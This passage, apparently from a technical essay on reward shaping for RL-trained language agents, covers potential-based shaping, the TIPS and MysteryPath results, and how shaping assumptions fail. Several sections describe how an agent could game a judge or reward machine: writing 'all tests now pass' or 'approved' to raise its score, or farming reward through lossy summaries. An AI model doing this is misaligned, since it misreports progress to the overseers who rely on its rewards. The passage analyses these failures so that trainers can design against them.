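These results don't cover how fast a model learns or which policy it has when training stops. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) demonstrates this clearly with small agents that have to remember what they find. In its MysteryPath task, an agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the episode, so the agent can succeed by remembering where it went wrong.

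They trained six network types under four reward rules. The rules changed only the reward, and each success rate is an average over ten runs:

| Reward | LSTM | RetNet | GatedDeltaNet | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| also +0.1 for progress along the hidden path | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| also −1/128 for each wrong step | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
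| also a tiny reward for re-entering known tiles | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Like a milestone reward from hidden state checks, the progress reward gives the agent information it can't observe directly. It helped the networks that could remember the path, but not the one without memory.

The other two additions leave the best policy unchanged, by the paper's calculation. A perfect agent takes no wrong steps, so it never incurs the penalty, and collecting the reward for known tiles forever is worth only about 0.16, compared with 1 for the goal. Training still failed, and under the penalty the agents learned to stay on tiles they knew to be safe until time ran out. Adding a bonus for new observations brought RetNet and GatedDeltaNet back to between 0.55 and 0.59, so the networks could still learn the task. These rewards aren't potential differences, but the failures show that leaving the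 best policy unchanged isn't enough to make a reward harmless.

Proper potential differences can fail too. Some runs never learned the wall task, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that these got stuck in loops because a negative potential rewards standing still. They raised the potential by a constant so that it slightly penalized standing still, but the loops remained.

The theorem does not cover generalisation. Two models can have equal returns on the training tasks while one relies on reading error messages and the other on memorised file names, and shaping can influence which of them training produces.

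### Potentials that change during training

A judge or value model that scores transcripts often changes while the policy trains. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that policy invariance can survive such changes if the reward for a step that starts under version k of the potential is

Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* restates the requirements that the potentials be known when the agent takes the step and that shaping not change the task's transitions or reward. For tasks that end, the terminal potential must not depend on the last action. Setting it to zero ensures this.

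Each turn's reward still has to subtract the value that the previous turn's reward added, which is easy to get wrong when rollouts take hours and the trainer updates the judge in the meantime. Storing each score and using it for both turns solves this, and also works for a judge whose scores vary between calls. Another option is to rescore every prefix of the finished rollout with one version of the judge. That version must not have been trained on the rollout, because its scores would then contain information about what the agent did later.

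A potential that depends on the policy raises a deeper problem, because the constant shift relies on all policies sharing one Φ. For example, the potential might be 0.1 times the log-probability a model assigns to the right answer. If two models both succeed 40% of the time, but before any search the first gives the answer a log-probability of −2 and the second −6, subtracting the starting potential adds 0.2 to the first model's return and 0.6 to the second's. Their shaped returns are then 0.6 and 1.0. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a guarantee for such a potential covers an enlarged process that includes the learner and doesn't carry over to the original task. Computing the potential with a frozen copy of the model for each batch avoids the problem, since every possible update is then scored with the same potential.

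### TIPS: a potential scored by a copy of the policy

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, built such a potential for models that answer questions with up to four searches. A frozen copy of the policy, called the teacher, reads the transcript after each search. The potential is the logarithm of the total probability that the teacher gives to the accepted answers:

Φ(S) = log Σₘ p_teacher(answer m | S)

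Each turn gets a reward of α times the change in Φ. If a search raises the probability of a correct answer from 2% to 30%, Φ rises by 2.7, and with α = 0.1 the reward is 0.27. The trainer knows the answers but the agent doesn't, so the potential is similar to a state check against a hidden solution.

Xie and colleagues trained on two collections of questions and tested on seven. With their method, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers exactly matched an accepted one 41.7% of the time on average, compared with 37.3% for PPO with outcome reward alone. The gain was largest on questions that require several linked searches, with the score on one such collection rising from 32.9% to 43.0%. On two collections of simpler questions that the model hadn't trained on, the score rose by about one point. The method also outperformed PPO on four other models, by 7% to 34% in relative terms. Scoring the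 transcripts made each training step use about 12% more computation and take 16–18% longer. The results tables give no error ranges, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

Their comparison of different rewards for the same model bears on earlier questions about milestones:

| Training method and reward | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 28.5 |
| PPO, outcome only | 37.3 |
| PPO, fixed reward for each successful tool call | 29.5 |
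| PPO, reward only for new highs in the potential | 35.2 |
| PPO, every change in the potential | 40.9 |

Rewarding every successful tool call produced a worse model than outcome reward alone. Rewarding only new highs, the continuous version of a first-achievement bonus, scored 5.7 points below the rule that also penalises falls. Xie and colleagues suggest that rewarding only new highs discards useful negative signals. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two rules on language agents, though it covers one model and one kind of task.

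The teacher worked best when it was a copy of the policy, refreshed every 200 training steps. A copy kept fixed for all 500 steps worked less well but still beat PPO. With another model family or a stronger trained model as the teacher, the 7-billion-parameter policy fell to 29–30%, well below plain PPO.

Xie and colleagues' proof that their reward preserves the optimal policy is correct if the final potential is zero. Subtracting a constant from Φ can't always enforce this, contrary to their claim, because rollouts end in different transcripts with different potentials, and one constant can make only one value zero. Their published pseudocode doesn't set the last potential to zero in each rollout. The training code may differ, since the pseudocode is a sketch for a cost estimate and averages over the accepted answers where the definition sums.

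The correction changes the rewards. Suppose the teacher's probability of a correct answer rises from 2% to 30% and the agent then answers. Without the correction, the rollout gets 0.27 even if the answer is wrong, as partial credit for finding evidence. With the correction, the last turn adds 0.12, for a total of 0.39. An agent that answers at once, with the probability still at 2%, gets the whole 0.39 on that turn. The totals are equal, as the theorem requires, but with an untrained critic, answering early could look attractive, as stepping into lava did in the grid world.

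The experiments don't show which version produced the gains. If the terminal potential is zero, the reward acts only as a baseline, and a badly matched teacher would hurt by adding noise. If it isn't zero, some credit is left over, and the same teacher would reward the wrong searches. Comparing runs with and without a zero terminal potential would separate these explanations. The potential is also a logarithm, which has no lower limit, while the result for history potentials requires a bounded potential, so a trainer should set a floor on the probability.

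The teacher reads the agent's reasoning as well as the search results, so the agent's own words can change the potential. The risk is small when the score depends on a hidden answer, because the agent has to know the answer to raise the score on purpose. It is larger when a judge estimates progress from the text alone, since a sentence like "all tests now pass" may be enough to raise the score. A zero terminal potential cancels the reward for such sentences over the rollout. Letting the judge read only tool output removes most of the agent's opportunity to raise the score this way.

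### Cut-offs and shortened contexts

A transcript agent usually has a token budget, and the workspace doesn't show how much of it remains. A potential computed only from the workspace is therefore the same for a migration with two of three checks true whether 30,000 tokens remain or 300, although the migration will almost certainly fail with 300. The guarantee still holds, but the potential is a poor baseline. A trainer can let Φ depend on the number of remaining tokens, since the agent's past output determines it. A turn that the budget cuts off halfway gets a shaping reward of minus the last stored potential, like any other final turn.

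Long rollouts also outgrow the model's context window. The harness, the program surrounding the model, then deletes old turns or replaces them with a summary. Potentials defined on the workspace or on the trainer's complete log are unaffected, because this only limits the policy's memory. A potential computed from the visible context is less safe, because a context that shrinks can recur, which makes loops possible again.

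Suppose a judge scores the visible context 0.6 before the harness summarises it and 0.4 afterwards, because the summary leaves out a test result. The agent reruns the test, the score returns to 0.6, and the turn gets a reward of +0.2. If this happens after each of five summaries, the agent collects 1.0 without making progress, as much as the reward for completing the task. If the agent writes the summaries, training can teach it to leave things out. The trainer can prevent this by including the −0.2 in the reward for the summary step, or by subtracting the stored 0.6 instead of the new 0.4 from the next turn's score.

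Some trainers store the text before and after a summary as separate training samples, but they should still calculate return-to-go across the boundary. Otherwise the earlier turns and the summary get no credit for the final outcome, even though a detail missing from the summary may determine that outcome.

### Events in text and a machine state that the agent can't see

A reward machine for a language agent may have to detect events from text. Suppose the labelling function records the database owner's permission whenever "approved" appears in the mail thread. It will also fire on "not approved". If the machine supplies only a potential and the terminal potential is zero, this error cancels over the rollout, as any error in the potential would. If the machine decides the outcome reward, the agent gets 1 for a migration that the owner refused. The error is worse if the function also reads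 the agent's messages, because the agent can then trigger the event by writing "approved" itself. The trainer should label events from records that the agent can't edit, and store each label so that a later call to a judge model can't change it.

The trainer must also decide whether to show the machine state to the model. The hidden-state argument applies to the pair of workspace and machine state, so hiding the machine state doesn't affect the guarantee for shaping. But it can lower what the best policy achieves. In the meeting example, cancelling the room makes the old invitation invalid. An agent whose context no longer contains the cancellation has no evidence that it needs to send a new invitation.

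Adding a line such as "room booked, no valid invitation" to each tool result would solve this, but the deployed agent must then receive these lines too, or it will lack information it has learned to rely on. Showing the state also tells the agent immediately which actions pass a check, which makes faulty checks easier to find and exploit.

The machine state can't replace the transcript either. Malegaonkar and colleagues call a machine "perfect" if its state, together with the latest observation and the next action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. An agent that sees a perfect machine's state needs no other memory. But the machine that gives the right rewards in MysteryPath has a single non-terminal state and records nothing about the path. The migration machine records that a backup came first but not where the agent put it. The study didn't test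 agents that could see the machine state, and it trained small networks on grids and recall tasks. A language model can reread its context, so memory may limit it less until the harness starts deleting text.

### Assumptions and repairs

| Assumption | Status for a transcript agent | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| States can recur | True of the workspace only. On transcripts, every extra reward is a potential difference | Define Φ on the workspace where possible, and rely on the terminal condition |
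| The policy sees the state | Not needed for ranking policies by expected return | None for the guarantee; show what the task requires the agent to know |
| The terminal potential is zero | Essential | Subtract the last stored potential on the final turn, including at cut-offs |
| Shaping and returns use the same discount | Essential | Use γ = 1 in both |
| The potential is fixed | Fails if the judge changes during a rollout or each policy supplies its own Φ | Freeze one copy per batch, or store each score and subtract the same value |
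| Φ depends only on the past | Fails if a judge reads the finished transcript or the trainer centres scores with later tokens | Score each prefix without the text that follows |
| Φ is bounded | Fails for log-probabilities | Set a floor |
| The context keeps the whole history | Fails when the harness deletes or summarises text | Use the workspace or the complete log, or carry the stored potential across the gap |
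| Event labels are correct | Not needed for the shaping total; needed if the machine sets the outcome reward | Label from records that the agent can't edit |
| The policy knows the machine state | Not needed for shaping; may limit the best achievable result | Show the state in training and in use, or keep the relevant events in context |
| The trainer uses the total reward as it is | Fails when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation | Subtract the mean without dividing |
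| Shaping speeds up learning and transfers to new tasks | Never guaranteed | Compare with outcome reward alone on held-out tasks |
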